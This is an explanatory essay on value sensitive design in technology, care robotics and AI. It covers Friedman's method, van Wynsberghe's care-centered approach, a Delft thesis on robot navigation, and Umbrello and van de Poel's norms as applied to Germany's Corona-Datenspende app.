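# Value sensitive design applied to artificial intelligence and robotics

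## What value sensitive design is and what it leaves open

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking ethically important values into account throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, who works on human-computer interaction, developed it in the 1990s with the psychologist Peter Kahn and, later, the computer scientist Alan Borning. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace it to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analyzed human agency and the responsible design of computer systems. The name first appeared in print in the mid-1990s. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the method. Other researchers have since applied it to energy systems, manufacturing and autonomous vehicles, and more recently to care robots and AI.

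*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition covers morning tea as well as justice, but the method concentrates on values with moral weight, such as fairness and human welfare. Friedman and colleagues hold that a designer can make a value easier or harder to realize but cannot guarantee it. They reject both the idea that designers simply inscribe values into an artifact and the idea that society alone determines what an artifact does. For example, an online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account and hard for anyone to keep a meeting private, but what happens in a particular office still depends on what the people there want from it.

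### Stakeholders and the three investigations

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system but never use it. Designers often forget indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerized medical records, whose designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but gave too little weight to patients' privacy. One person can be in both groups, such as a planner who runs a simulation of a city's growth and also lives in that city.

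Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues applied the distinction in a study of offices without windows. They wanted to know whether workers there would benefit from a large plasma screen showing a live view of the plaza outside. VSD splits an inquiry like this into three kinds of investigation.

The conceptual investigation concerns which values are at stake, what they mean and how to trade them off. The researchers started from psychological work on nature and health, including a finding that surgical patients recovered better with a view of trees than of a brick wall. They therefore expected the screen to serve health, emotional well-being and creativity. At this stage they also noticed that privacy was at stake for the people crossing the plaza, who would never see the screen but whose images the camera would send into the office without their knowledge.

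In the empirical investigation, researchers study the people. For the office workers, the team compared a real window, the screen and a blank covering, and recorded heart rate, eye gaze and performance on cognitive and creative tasks. In early results, participants looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but when they looked for thirty seconds or more, the real window gave better recovery from mild stress. For the passers-by, the team surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30 in depth. More women than men worried about the camera, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person saw it or millions did. Men in the plaza also worried more than men who had sat in front of the screen, while women's answers did not differ between the two positions. A designer who had asked only the users would therefore have underestimated the objection, at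 least among men.

The technical investigation examines which values a technology's properties support or hinder. Some workplace video systems transmit a blurred picture, which protects the privacy of the people in view, while others transmit a sharp one, which lets colleagues see who is present and what they are doing. Choosing between them means favoring privacy or awareness, even if the engineer does not think of it that way. Technical investigation also includes building something new to serve a value identified in the conceptual work. The three kinds of investigation have no fixed order, and a team is supposed to go back and forth among them.

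### From a value to a requirement

Engineers still need a way to turn values into design requirements. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy for this step in 2013, and Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) later adapted it for AI in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*. The hierarchy has three levels: values at the top, norms in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. Norms are rules for what a value requires in a given setting.

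An early VSD project on web browsers fits the scheme well, although the project came a decade earlier. The value was informed consent, and the technology was the cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer. Friedman and her collaborators drew on research ethics to break consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked how the two leading browsers had changed over five years, starting in 1995. Cookies had become more visible and users had more options, but in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without disclosing this to the user.

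For disclosure, the value is informed consent, and one norm that follows from it is that the browser must let users know when a site stores a cookie and what benefit or harm they can expect. One requirement under that norm, which the team built into the Mozilla browser, is that every cookie produces an entry in a sidebar, red if the cookie comes from a third party and green otherwise. A tester can measure whether the browser meets this requirement. If a page stores twelve cookies, four of them from third parties, the sidebar must show four red entries and eight green ones.

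Going back up the chain gives the reason for each step. The sidebar is there so that users know about the cookies, and they need to know because they cannot consent otherwise. An engineer who is short of screen space can see from this that the sidebar can be replaced as long as users still learn about the cookies. The upward check also exposes a gap. Twelve colored entries show the user that the cookies exist, but not their benefits or harms, so the browser could pass the test and still fall short of the norm. The team added a second mechanism, which gave information about a cookie when the user asked for it.

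The downward steps are not deductions. A pop-up question before every cookie would also seem to satisfy the criterion of agreement, and more strictly. But trials during development led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Users who are constantly asked about trivial matters may stop paying attention before a serious question arrives, or click through every question by rote. So an empirical result changed the designers' original account of consent.

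### An early study of a robot

Friedman and Kahn soon turned to robots. In *Hardware companions?* (2003), Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analyzed 6,438 spontaneous postings about AIBO, a robotic dog that Sony sold as a pet. The postings came from three online discussion forums, according to a University of Washington news release, *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002). *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that 182 adult owners wrote them.

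The researchers coded the postings by how the owners conceived of the robot. Three quarters of the owners wrote of AIBO as a piece of machinery, which the study calls technological essences. But 49% also gave it life-like essences, 60% credited it with mental states, and 59% described some social rapport with it. These categories overlap. The last category, moral standing, covered whether AIBO deserves respect, has rights, or is morally responsible for what it does. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the study's finding that only 12% of forum members affirmed that AIBO had any moral standing. If the base is the 182 owners, that is about 22 people.

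An advantage of this method over an interview is that no researcher prompted the owners to talk about minds or rights. But the 12% therefore reflects only what people chose to bring up, and an owner who never mentioned rights may still have had a view. The sample is also skewed, since people who buy a robot dog and then write about it on a forum are presumably fonder of it than owners who put theirs away.

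Still, the pattern matters for design. The same group at Washington was working with researchers at Purdue University to find out whether a robotic pet could give elderly people some of the benefits of a real one. The forum study suggests that many people will feel companionship with such a machine and that few will think they owe it anything. The percentages don't settle whether this is good. One designer could take the 60% who saw mental states in AIBO as proof that the product works, while another could take the same figure as a warning that it misleads people and make the next model less lifelike.

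VSD is easily confused with two neighboring fields, machine ethics and AI alignment. Machine ethics concerns a machine's own moral reasoning, such as how a hospital robot should decide whether to report that a patient has refused medication. AI alignment concerns training a system to act as people intend. VSD addresses the people who design, use and regulate a technology, and it applies just as well to a technology that does no reasoning. The cookie sidebar makes no moral decisions, and neither did AIBO in any serious sense. VSD can also lead to a changed workplace rule or a decision not to build the technology. The philosopher Philip Brey (2009) places VSD outside ethics altogether, as an approach within computer science, specifically information systems design. That classification is relevant to the objections below, because critics have asked how much ethics the method contains.

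### Where the values come from

Friedman and colleagues offer designers a list of thirteen values: privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, environmental sustainability, freedom from bias, property and ownership, universal usability (making everyone a successful user), identity, courtesy and calmness. Some critics, including Christopher Le Dantec and his colleagues, think it is a mistake to begin with any list. They argue that researchers who do so risk overlooking values that matter in the case at hand but aren't on the list. These critics would rather elicit the values from the stakeholders.

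Friedman and colleagues describe their list as a heuristic and do not claim it is complete. They name some of the values they left out, including compassion, warmth and kindness. That is candid, but it does not help much in practice, because the omissions include the values most obviously relevant to someone designing a robot to lift and wash patients.

Umbrello and van de Poel point out that designers trying to elicit values from stakeholders may never identify a crucial group, and that the stakeholders they do find may fail to put an important value into words. Skilled interviewing helps with the second problem. Friedman and colleagues imagine an elderly person with a home video system who does not mind the family knowing that visitors come, but does not want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why, the person says that there might be a new friend, and that this is not the family's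 business. A direct question about privacy might not have produced such an exact answer. But people also express values with no ethical weight, such as a preference for a certain screen color, and more careful interviewing will only produce more of these.

In practice a project can use both sources. The team behind UrbanSim, a simulation for planning cities, first committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy. It left stakeholders to decide on everything else, from walkable neighborhoods to room for business expansion, and they could choose which simulation results to compare. Umbrello and van de Poel also want to combine elicitation with a list, to which they add technology-specific principles for AI. Using both sources seems sensible, but it gives the designer more candidate values and no rule for choosing among them.

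In 2011, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits criticized VSD mainly for lacking an ethical theory for deciding which values ought to count and how to settle conflicts between them. If a value is whatever people consider important, the design process treats mere preferences and moral claims alike. A designer who then builds in whatever a survey favored has inferred what people should value from what they do value.

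Friedman and colleagues warn of this danger in their chapter, noting that "is" does not imply "ought", and they assign the moral questions to the conceptual investigation. But the moral theories they cite there disagree. In the plaza example, a consequentialist, who judges an act by its results, might accept a slight loss of privacy for the passers-by in return for healthier office workers. A follower of Kant could object that nobody may use people in this way without their consent, whatever the gain. The conceptual investigation can set out this disagreement clearly but offers no way to settle it.

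In a later reply, Friedman and Hendry concede part of the point. They accept that early versions of VSD made no explicit moral commitments, and they commit the method to at least three universal values: human well-being, justice and dignity. These values give a designer grounds to refuse a stakeholder who wants a system that discriminates, even if that stakeholder's view is sincere. But the method does not rank the three values, and in the plaza the well-being of one group conflicts with the dignity of another.

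A more practical answer is that designers can often manage without a ranking. Friedman and colleagues advise them to treat a conflict of values as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between two sides. If the camera blurs every face, the office worker still sees the fountain and the sky, and the passer-by keeps most of their privacy. This is probably the best defense of VSD as a working method, and it covers many cases. The approach fails when no such design exists. The advice then is for stakeholders to discuss the conflict at length, and the outcome depends on who takes part and how much power they have. Manders-Huits wanted an explicit and justified ethical starting point instead. Aimee van Wynsberghe supplied one for health care robots by building the method on the ethics of care.

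## Van Wynsberghe's care-centered approach to robots

Care-centered value sensitive design (CCVSD) began as van Wynsberghe's doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care* (2012), written under Philip Brey at the University of Twente. In it, she noted that a robot at the bedside seems worse than a human nurse, but that human caregivers cannot work around the clock, often fall short of good practice, and in some cases abuse their patients. She therefore took no general position for or against care robots, and asked how to design and introduce them so that they support the fundamental values of care. Her answer, CCVSD, takes its values from care ethics.

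Care ethicists begin a moral analysis with the relationships, roles and responsibilities in a situation. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, Van Wynsberghe (2016) answers Manders-Huits's objection that VSD lacks a normative foundation by proposing care ethics as one. She accepts that another theory, such as consequentialism, could also serve. She says that after identifying the roles and responsibilities, a designer still has to weigh consequences and duties. A designer can therefore use care ethics to decide which values to look at first, but not to rank them.

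### Tronto's four stages

The values come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who in 1993 described care as a process with four stages, each with a "moral element" for judging how well it goes. In "caring about", someone notices a need, which takes attentiveness. In "caring for", someone accepts responsibility for meeting it. "Care giving" is the physical work, which takes competence. "Care receiving" concerns whether the care met the need. Its moral element is reciprocity (Tronto calls it responsiveness), meaning the care receiver's active part in the process.

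Suppose a patient cannot reach a glass of water. A good nurse notices the patient's dry lips, takes responsibility for helping, tilts the glass so that the patient does not choke, and waits to see whether the patient wants more. A robot arm could tilt the glass perfectly but be unable to do the other three things.

In her slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, van Wynsberghe holds that the values in World Health Organization documents and nursing-home mission statements all fall under Tronto's four elements or resemble them. But when a nurse draws the curtain before bathing someone, the obvious value is privacy, which is a separate value on Friedman's list of thirteen. In Tronto's scheme, privacy has to count as part of attentiveness or competence, so a designer working from the four elements could miss it.

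### Comparing a practice before and after the robot

Van Wynsberghe's framework has five components:

- the context, such as a hospital ward or a private home
- the practice, such as lifting or feeding
- the actors involved
- the type of robot, which may assist a caregiver, enable one to do more, or replace one
- the way the moral elements appear in the practice

The same robot can be judged differently when any of these changes. Van Wynsberghe says in *Designing robots with care*, a University of Twente news item about her doctorate, that nobody can simply call one robot suitable for care and another unsuitable.

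The method then has six steps:

1. Observe the care practice before the robot arrives, and read the relevant literature.
2. Work out how the moral elements appear in that practice, and who has which role and responsibility.
3. Describe the robot's capabilities and appearance or, if there is no prototype yet, what they ought to be.
4. Analyze the practice again with the robot in it.
5. Compare the results of steps 2 and 4.
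6. Recommend changes to the design or to policy.

Step 2 has to describe the practice as it is, including its faults. A team can repeat steps 3 to 6 with each new prototype.

Her slides apply a shorter version to lifting a patient in a nursing home. Without a robot, a nurse uses a remote-controlled mechanical lift. The patient hangs too high for eye contact, nobody touches them, and the nurse may attend more to the remote than to the patient. Van Wynsberghe considers two Japanese robots. RI-MAN lifts the patient by itself, so all four elements pass to the machine. HAL is an exoskeleton that takes part of the weight while a human does the lifting. With HAL, attentiveness and reciprocity stay between caregiver and patient, and the robot shares only in competence and responsibility. She recommends HAL for hospitals and nursing homes, and suggests that RI-MAN may suit a private home.

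Van Wynsberghe's starting point is a real mechanical lift rather than an ideal nurse, so HAL rates better than both current practice and RI-MAN. But the case against RI-MAN depends on trust. Patients who trust their caregivers are more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take their medication, and van Wynsberghe asks whether a patient who relies on a robot for lifting will still trust the human caregiver later. The method alone cannot answer this empirical question.

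### The wee-bot

The lifting example is an evaluation of existing robots. In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* (2013), van Wynsberghe starts from a care practice and proposes a new robot for it. The "wee-bot" would collect and test urine samples from children in cancer treatment. Nurses now do this job, which is risky for them because the urine of a patient on chemotherapy can contain toxic drugs.

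Van Wynsberghe has the robot wait for deliberate cues from the nurse before it moves to the next part of its task or finishes, whereas an engineer might want to automate the whole job. This is meant to keep the nurse present, attentive and responsible while the robot handles the dangerous material. The design fits easily into the value hierarchy. Attentiveness is the value, a norm under it is that the nurse stays involved throughout the procedure, and a requirement that testers can check is that the robot never proceeds without a cue.

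Because the nurse must give it a cue, the wee-bot saves less of the nurse's time than a fully automatic machine would, which matters on a short-staffed ward. The 2013 paper presents the wee-bot as proof that ethical values can become technical requirements. The design does support that claim, but it cannot show that the requirement would achieve its purpose, since a busy nurse could give the cue from the doorway without looking at the child.

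### Which practices count as care

The 2016 paper extends the method to service robots in shops, homes and farms, so van Wynsberghe must define which activities count as care practices. She sets two conditions: the practice must respond to another's need, and the caregiver and care receiver must meet that need through reciprocal, intentional interaction. If a practice fails either condition, CCVSD should not be used to evaluate a robot in that practice.

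A need is something a person cannot survive or be well without. People need water but only want beer, so a bartending robot fails van Wynsberghe's test. She does not commit to a theory of well-being, so entertainment could count as a need. A robot that dances for an audience would still fail, because it performs the same way whatever the audience needs. A robot that plays games with its owner might pass.

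In most of the hard cases, whether a robot's work counts as a care practice depends on whether the recipient acts with intention. Robotic milking counts because a cow walks up to the robot to relieve the swelling in her milk glands, and the robot responds. Robotic tomato picking does not, because a tomato doesn't intentionally signal that it is ripe. Disinfecting a pharmaceutical factory meets a need for sterility, but it isn't a care practice either, because the robot responds to the air, which has no intentions. Van Wynsberghe also disagrees with Tronto about whether technologies can need care, because a broken machine takes no deliberate part in its own repair.

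Infants and people in a coma need and deserve care, she says, but currently cannot take part in a reciprocal interaction as she defines it. A baby stops crying when fed, but does not knowingly tell the nurse that it has had enough, as another patient might.

If CCVSD applies only where the care receiver reciprocates with intention, it seems not to cover a robot that feeds infants or turns unconscious patients in bed, though van Wynsberghe does not draw this consequence. Those are the people least able to protect themselves from a bad machine. The method would cover people with advanced dementia at some times and not at others, perhaps within the same day.

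One solution is to apply the conditions to kinds of practice rather than to individual patients. Bathing is normally reciprocal, so it would remain a care practice even when a particular patient is unconscious. Van Wynsberghe's remark that such people lack the capacity only "at that moment" is compatible with this reading. Another solution is to relax what counts as intention. The cow example gives some reason to do this, because it is hard to see why walking to a machine to relieve discomfort is intentional when crying to relieve hunger is only a change of state. A relaxed condition would include the infant, though probably not the patient in a coma. Either solution seems better than the strict reading, but a designer needs to know which one applies before starting step 1.

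A robot that meets both conditions is not necessarily good. Van Wynsberghe distinguishes robots that preserve reciprocity, enhance it, damage it, or become partners in it. A robot waiter that replaces the human one eliminates the exchange between server and customer, whereas one that helps them communicate faster may improve it. She recommends designing new robots to preserve or enhance reciprocity.

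### When to use a robot, and what design cannot reach

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recommend deciding whether to use a robot at all by looking at the nature of the activity. A robot may take over activities that matter mainly for their result, but those whose value lies partly in how people carry them out should arguably stay with humans. The answer depends largely on how finely one describes the work. For example, bathing a patient as a whole should stay with humans, though a robot can fetch the towels.

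Liedo, van Grunsven and Marin (2024), in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, call CCVSD arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots. Their objection concerns paid workers' emotional labor, the work of managing feelings and forming bonds as part of a job. This work can be rewarding, but employers can also exploit it, and better robot design alone does not remove the conditions that let them. For example, HAL's design preserves the nurse's contact with each patient she lifts, as van Wynsberghe intends. But if the nursing home then schedules twice as many lifts per shift because each one is easier on her back, she has twice as many people to comfort for the same pay.

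CCVSD can partly address this, because step 2 records who carries which responsibility and step 6 allows recommendations on policy. But the analysis covers one practice and the people in it. Other people set wages and staffing levels, and they may never see the engineer's report. The objection therefore seems right about the method's limits, but it gives no reason to design the exoskeleton differently.

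### Evidence from use

The method has little empirical research behind it for its age. In *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, Vetter and colleagues (2024) knew of no empirical study that had followed the CCVSD methodology. Other authors had extended the framework, for instance by adding touch, or had only cited it. Vetter and colleagues' own work drew on a small Austrian sample. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (2021) discusses care robots for the elderly alongside principles for AI.

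Some evidence on VSD for robots comes from outside health care. In *A robot with human values*, a study from Wageningen, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues applied VSD to a robotic system for agriculture and food. They concluded, with reservations, that it broadened the technical researchers' perspective. This is a benefit to the design team, but it leaves open whether the robot improved.

The most detailed attempt to use CCVSD is a Delft master's thesis, *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026). Landuyt did an internship at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics firm with 10 to 20 staff and a background in nuclear technology. The task was to make a wheeled robot called Tiago move considerately through care corridors while carrying goods. It is debatable whether this project meets van Wynsberghe's conditions. Delivering supplies can be a care practice, but the people the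 robot passes are mostly bystanders, or indirect stakeholders in VSD's terms.

Landuyt began with interviews of 19 people, including engineers and caregivers. Both groups wanted to help patients, but they used the same words for different things:

| Value | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body language | A sensor detecting an obstacle |
| Responsibility | Relieving the staff's workload | Legal liability for failures |
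| Competence | Patients trust the robot | The robot completes its task |
| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | A light or click confirms a command |
| Reciprocity | The chat over coffee is part of care | Nice to have, but secondary |
| Justice | Including older people | One standard solution |

Landuyt separates responsiveness from reciprocity, which van Wynsberghe treats as one element. Landuyt does not claim that the definitions hold for the two professions in general. Some of the contrast may also come from the setting, since an engineer who calls attentiveness a sensor trigger is describing the kind of attentiveness a machine can have. Still, members of a team could agree to build an "attentive" robot while meaning very different things by the word.

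The engineers also found a gap in the six steps. Step 3 describes the robot and step 4 evaluates the practice with the robot in it, but no step between them covers how to build the robot. One engineer said that the framework gave "limited guidance for day-to-day development". Van Wynsberghe allows teams to speculate about a future robot in step 3 and to repeat the later steps, so the sequence is less rigid than Landuyt makes it look. But repeating an evaluation does not show a programmer what code to write. Landuyt filled the gap with van de Poel's value hierarchy, turning responsiveness into the norm that people should be able to read the robot's intentions from its movement, and that norm into the requirement that the path planner signal which way the robot is going.

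### What the code and the simulations showed

To meet this requirement Landuyt adapted an existing method called social momentum. Every 0.05 seconds the planner generates 250 possible paths, looks three seconds ahead, and picks a path with a low total cost:

J = w(goal) × C(goal) + w(safe) × C(obstacles) + w(social) × C(momentum)

Each C is a cost and each w is its weight. The momentum term comes from the positions and velocities of the robot and a nearby person, and its sign shows which side they are passing each other on. Keeping the sign lowers the cost and switching sides raises it, so the robot commits to one side early and the person can see where it is heading.

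The code that Landuyt inherited had fixed weights of 11 for consistency in passing and 2 for progress toward the goal. Landuyt's reading that the robot valued politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency goes too far, because the weights multiply quantities with different units, and the ratio of their actual effects on the path could be quite different. The more important finding is that these numbers settled a trade-off between values, and nobody could change them without editing the source code.

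The simulator had a similar problem. The robot's laser sensor often failed to detect the animated people shown on the screen, so Landuyt had to write extra software before the robot could respond to them.

In simulation, the socially aware planner moved much more smoothly than the standard one. Its median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about 3 to 4 m/s³, compared with 12 to 14 for the standard planner in the two everyday scenarios. Landuyt took 5 as the limit for comfort. But in a narrow passage, its path was about 1.5 times the straight-line distance, compared with 1.2 for the standard planner, and it often came within 0.45 meters of people, which Landuyt counts as their intimate zone. By the thesis's measures, it therefore did better on attentiveness, measured by smoothness, but worse on safety and dignity.

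The comparison was also uneven because the standard planner had a map of the building, while the social one planned only locally and had trouble with walls. The simulated people followed fixed paths and kept walking even when they were about to hit the robot. Landuyt acknowledges that the experiment therefore could not test reciprocity.

### Who preferred which robot

Twenty evaluators then judged the two planners from pairs of short videos showing a busy hallway, a narrow pass and an emergency. Landuyt reports that hospital staff preferred the standard planner, which kept its lane and was predictable, while evaluators from the care home preferred the social one, which gave way. Landuyt concludes that no single style of navigation can suit both settings.

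The individual answers in the appendix do not support this. The appendix is meant to list all 20 evaluators but lists only 16. Of the six from hospitals, two of whom were robotics engineers, five chose the standard planner in the busy hallway and five in the narrow pass. But the seven from care homes also preferred the standard planner, by four to three in the hallway and six to one in the narrow pass. Even if the four missing evaluators all came from care homes and all chose the social planner, the care home evaluators would still have preferred the standard planner in the narrow pass, by six to five.

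The situation mattered much more than the institution. In the emergency, where a nurse rushes toward the robot, 14 of the 16 chose the social planner, including most of those who had rejected it in the hallway. This supports van Wynsberghe's view that a robot's merits depend on the circumstances, but it does not support separate settings for hospitals and care homes. The thesis is also inconsistent about those settings. In one place it recommends a small safety margin around people in hospitals and a large one in care homes, and in another it recommends the reverse.

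The evidence includes almost no care receivers. The abstract mentions them among the evaluators, but the breakdown of participants has only two "user/support representatives", and the appendix lists a single patient, who chose the standard planner in the hallway and the social one in the other two scenarios. This is a more serious weakness than the small sample because the method depends on the care receiver's active role.

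The evidence that the adapted method helped the engineers is weaker still. It comes from one firm, where Landuyt was designer, colleague and observer. The engineers said little when they saw the ethical requirements as text, but began to argue about them after seeing a diagram of the design cycle. Landuyt takes this as a sign that the tools were useful, but concedes that other researchers would find the result hard to reproduce.

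Landuyt suggests that future robots give care staff a slider between urgency and comfort instead of fixing the weights in the code. Staff could then see what each setting does and change it during a shift, but the patient in the corridor would still have no control over it.

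## Umbrello and van de Poel's norms for AI

Van Wynsberghe takes her values from the practice in which a robot will work, while Umbrello and van de Poel add values that depend on the technology. They argue that Friedman's thirteen values are not enough for AI because it raises ethical problems that ordinary software raises less or not at all. A system that learns from data can acquire features its designers neither intended nor foresaw, and people may be unable to work out how it reached a result.

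Umbrello and van de Poel change value sensitive design (VSD) in three ways. They add seven "AI for social good" (AI4SG) principles to the value hierarchy as norms, separate the values a design should promote from those it must respect, and extend the design process over the system's whole working life.

### Seven principles as norms

The principles come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues. Suppose a school wants software that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that it can offer them help. The principles would apply as follows:

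1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment: designers state requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release the system in small steps. The school tries the software on one year group and stops if it misses too many of the pupils who later leave.
2. Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors: people should not be able to get the result they want by gaming the inputs. If the software counts library loans as a sign of commitment, a pupil can borrow books and never open them.
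3. Receiver-contextualized intervention: the system acts in a way that suits the person's circumstances and leaves them a choice. A pupil can pick a tutor, a phone call or no help at all.
4. Receiver-contextualized explanation and transparent purposes: designers are open about what the system is for and explain its results in terms the recipient understands. Parents read that their child has missed nine lessons, and that the school uses the warning for tutoring and never for discipline.
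5. Privacy protection and data subject consent: designers protect personal data and ask people's permission to use it. The software doesn't read the school nurse's files unless the family agrees.
6. Situational fairness: designers remove variables that are irrelevant to the outcome and could bias it, along with proxies for them. The school leaves out ethnicity, and also surnames, which can reveal it.
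7. Human-friendly semanticization: the system leaves people room to make sense of things themselves. It reports that a pupil's attendance has fallen, and the teacher and pupil work out what that means.

In the value hierarchy, these norms fall under four values from the European Commission's expert group on AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm (or non-maleficence), fairness, and explicability. A system is explicable if people can understand how it works and someone is accountable for it. In the school, autonomy leads to the third principle, which leads to a requirement that every warning include a button for declining help.

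One principle can serve several values. Umbrello and van de Poel connect the prevention of harm to the fifth and sixth principles, while *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* connects autonomy to the third, fifth and seventh. Because the fifth principle concerns privacy, a designer who wants to drop a privacy requirement has to check the effect on both values.

The principles are also vaguer than the norms in the browser project, which specified what a user must learn about a cookie. Parents' income, for instance, probably helps to predict who drops out, so the school can't call it irrelevant, but using it may single out poor pupils. Situational fairness is too vague to determine whether the school should use it, so the school still needs a norm of its own. The principle is mainly useful for making sure that someone raises the question.

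### Promoted and respected values

Umbrello and van de Poel take values from three sources. The first is the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen aims such as good health and ending poverty, which they treat as the best available approximation of what humanity collectively wants. The second is the expert group's four values. The third is the context, including what stakeholders care about. Contextual values may be new, but more often they show how to interpret the other values in a particular case.

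A design should promote the Development Goals it serves, which become criteria to meet as far as possible. It must also respect the four AI values, which become constraints that any acceptable design must satisfy. Suppose a health agency can choose among three outbreak detectors. The first gives five days' warning but exposes patients' names, the second gives three days' warning and protects them, and the third protects them too but gives only one day. The agency rules out the first because it violates a constraint, and chooses the second because it gives more warning than the third.

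The norms treat the two kinds of value differently because each guards against a different failure. A system that meets every constraint may still benefit no one, so the designer also needs values to promote. But if privacy were only one more criterion, a large enough health benefit could always outweigh it. Putting respected values before promoted ones gives VSD part of the ranking that Manders-Huits found missing.

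Some evidence suggests that designers need the positive aim spelled out. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to center an AI concept on one value of their choice. The designers were better at recognizing harms than at saying what fulfilling the value would look like. This suggests that a team left to itself would produce more constraints than goals, although the exercise was not a full VSD process.

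*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, with Umbrello as first author, treats the four AI values as constraints in one place, but elsewhere as values to respect "as much as possible". A designer following the second wording could again trade these values against the benefits.

### Four phases and a German health app

The process has four phases: context analysis, value identification, formulating design requirements, and prototyping. A team may repeat them. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the phases with Corona-Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, released on April 7, 2020. Users volunteered heart rate, sleep and other data from fitness trackers and smartwatches, along with their age, weight and postal code.

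In the context analysis, Umbrello and van de Poel identify a tension between public health and the economy, which the app might ease by helping people return to work and travel. They also draw on public debate about corona apps. Employers or bus companies might demand that people use such an app, which would make it voluntary in name only. In the Netherlands, sixty scientists and other experts warned the government of stigma and a false sense of security. In the second phase, Umbrello and van de Poel name good health, the third Development Goal, as the value to be promoted and add the four values to be respected.

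For the third phase, they work through non-maleficence. Leaked data could harm donors, and even postal-code data could lead to discrimination against a district. They therefore derive the norms of privacy and situational fairness from non-maleficence, and then derive technical requirements from those norms. The privacy measures they mention include pseudonyms, storage on the user's own device, and automatic deletion after a set time. A suitable fairness requirement might be that false alarms are no more common in poor districts than in rich ones, which a tester could measure.

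The fourth phase is a series of trials of increasing size, as with a new drug. Umbrello and van de Poel think these trials should cover people's behavior as well as the software, because nobody can reliably predict how users will react without testing. They note that the institute was tempted to skip this phase because of the emergency, and suggest that doing so may have been unwise.

Umbrello and van de Poel acknowledge that they analyzed the app after its release. The example therefore shows that their scheme can describe an existing app, but not whether a team using it would have built a better one.

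They also mistakenly call Corona-Datenspende a contact-tracing app. The Robert Koch Institute's project page, *Corona-Datenspende*, gives the aim as a daily "Fever Map" showing where unusually many residents had symptoms, which did not require knowing who had met whom. Germany's contact-tracing app was a separate product released on June 16, 2020, as the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security reported in *This is what HGI scientists think of the new corona warning app* (2020).

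The mistake affects the analysis. Umbrello and van de Poel worry that users might switch off their phones to hide their contacts, but doing so would have hidden nothing from a fever map. It is more relevant that the map used data only from people who owned a fitness tracker and chose to take part, so it could have worked less well in districts with few participants. The error occurred in the context analysis, on which the other three phases depend, and no later phase corrected it.

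### What the security analysts found

Twelve days after the release, Tschirsich, Jäger and Zilch (2020) published a security analysis, *Blackbox-Sicherheitsbetrachtung Corona-Datenspende-App des RKI*, through the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They examined the app and its server from the outside, for a limited time and without breaking in. By then more than 400,000 people had linked a tracker to the app.

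Their most serious finding was that, with most trackers other than Apple's, the institute's server fetched the data directly from the manufacturer and only then replaced the names with pseudonyms. With Apple's health software, the data went from the donor's phone to the institute. To fetch data from the manufacturers, the server stored long-lived credentials that gave access to the donor's whole fitness history and, for four of the services, their full name. Anyone who broke into the server could therefore have matched health records to names. Deleting the app did not automatically end the server's access.

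A team using Umbrello and van de Poel's method could still have missed this flaw. It could have marked the requirement for pseudonyms as met, since the institute did use them. Going back up the hierarchy would have helped, because pseudonyms are meant to prevent whoever holds the data from knowing whose it is, and the stored credentials defeated that purpose. But the team would first have had to know about the credentials, and according to the app's privacy statement, the data came from the phone. Tschirsich and colleagues found that this was wrong by tracing the connections. Their remedy was to keep the credentials on the phone and remove the names there. This is close to the local storage that Umbrello and van de Poel recommend, so a team that had insisted on local storage from the start would probably have avoided the flaw.

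The analysts also found that anyone could create fake donors in any postal code. The government planned to use the results to decide on local restrictions, so an attacker could have simulated an outbreak to get a factory shut down. The second principle, on manipulating predictors, covers this kind of attack, but the worked example does not use it. A team that went through all seven principles would have had good reason to consider the attack.

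A third weakness was that the app displayed each donor's pseudonym as if it were harmless, although anyone who had it could use it like a password to change the donor's link to a tracker. Donors posted screenshots of it on social media. A small trial with a few hundred users could well have revealed this before the release.

### When constraints conflict

The fake donors were hard to stop partly because the institute had tried to protect privacy. It did not know who the donors were and, according to its privacy statement, kept no internet addresses that could identify them. The analysts argued that it therefore also could not prove that a donor had validly consented to the use of health data. They suggested cryptographic proofs that a pseudonym belongs to a real person or device. In principle, these could keep out fake donors while protecting the privacy of real ones, which fits Friedman's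 advice to look for a design that avoids the conflict.

Checking for bias is harder, because the institute must know which donors are immigrants to find out whether the fever map raises more false alarms among them. Privacy is a reason not to collect this information, and situational fairness, read literally, is a reason to delete it. Without it, the app would satisfy the wording of both norms, but nobody could tell whether it was biased. The institute could ask a sample of volunteers for the sensitive data and have an independent auditor hold it. Those volunteers would agree to give up some privacy, so this works only if the privacy constraint is read as requiring permission rather than secrecy.

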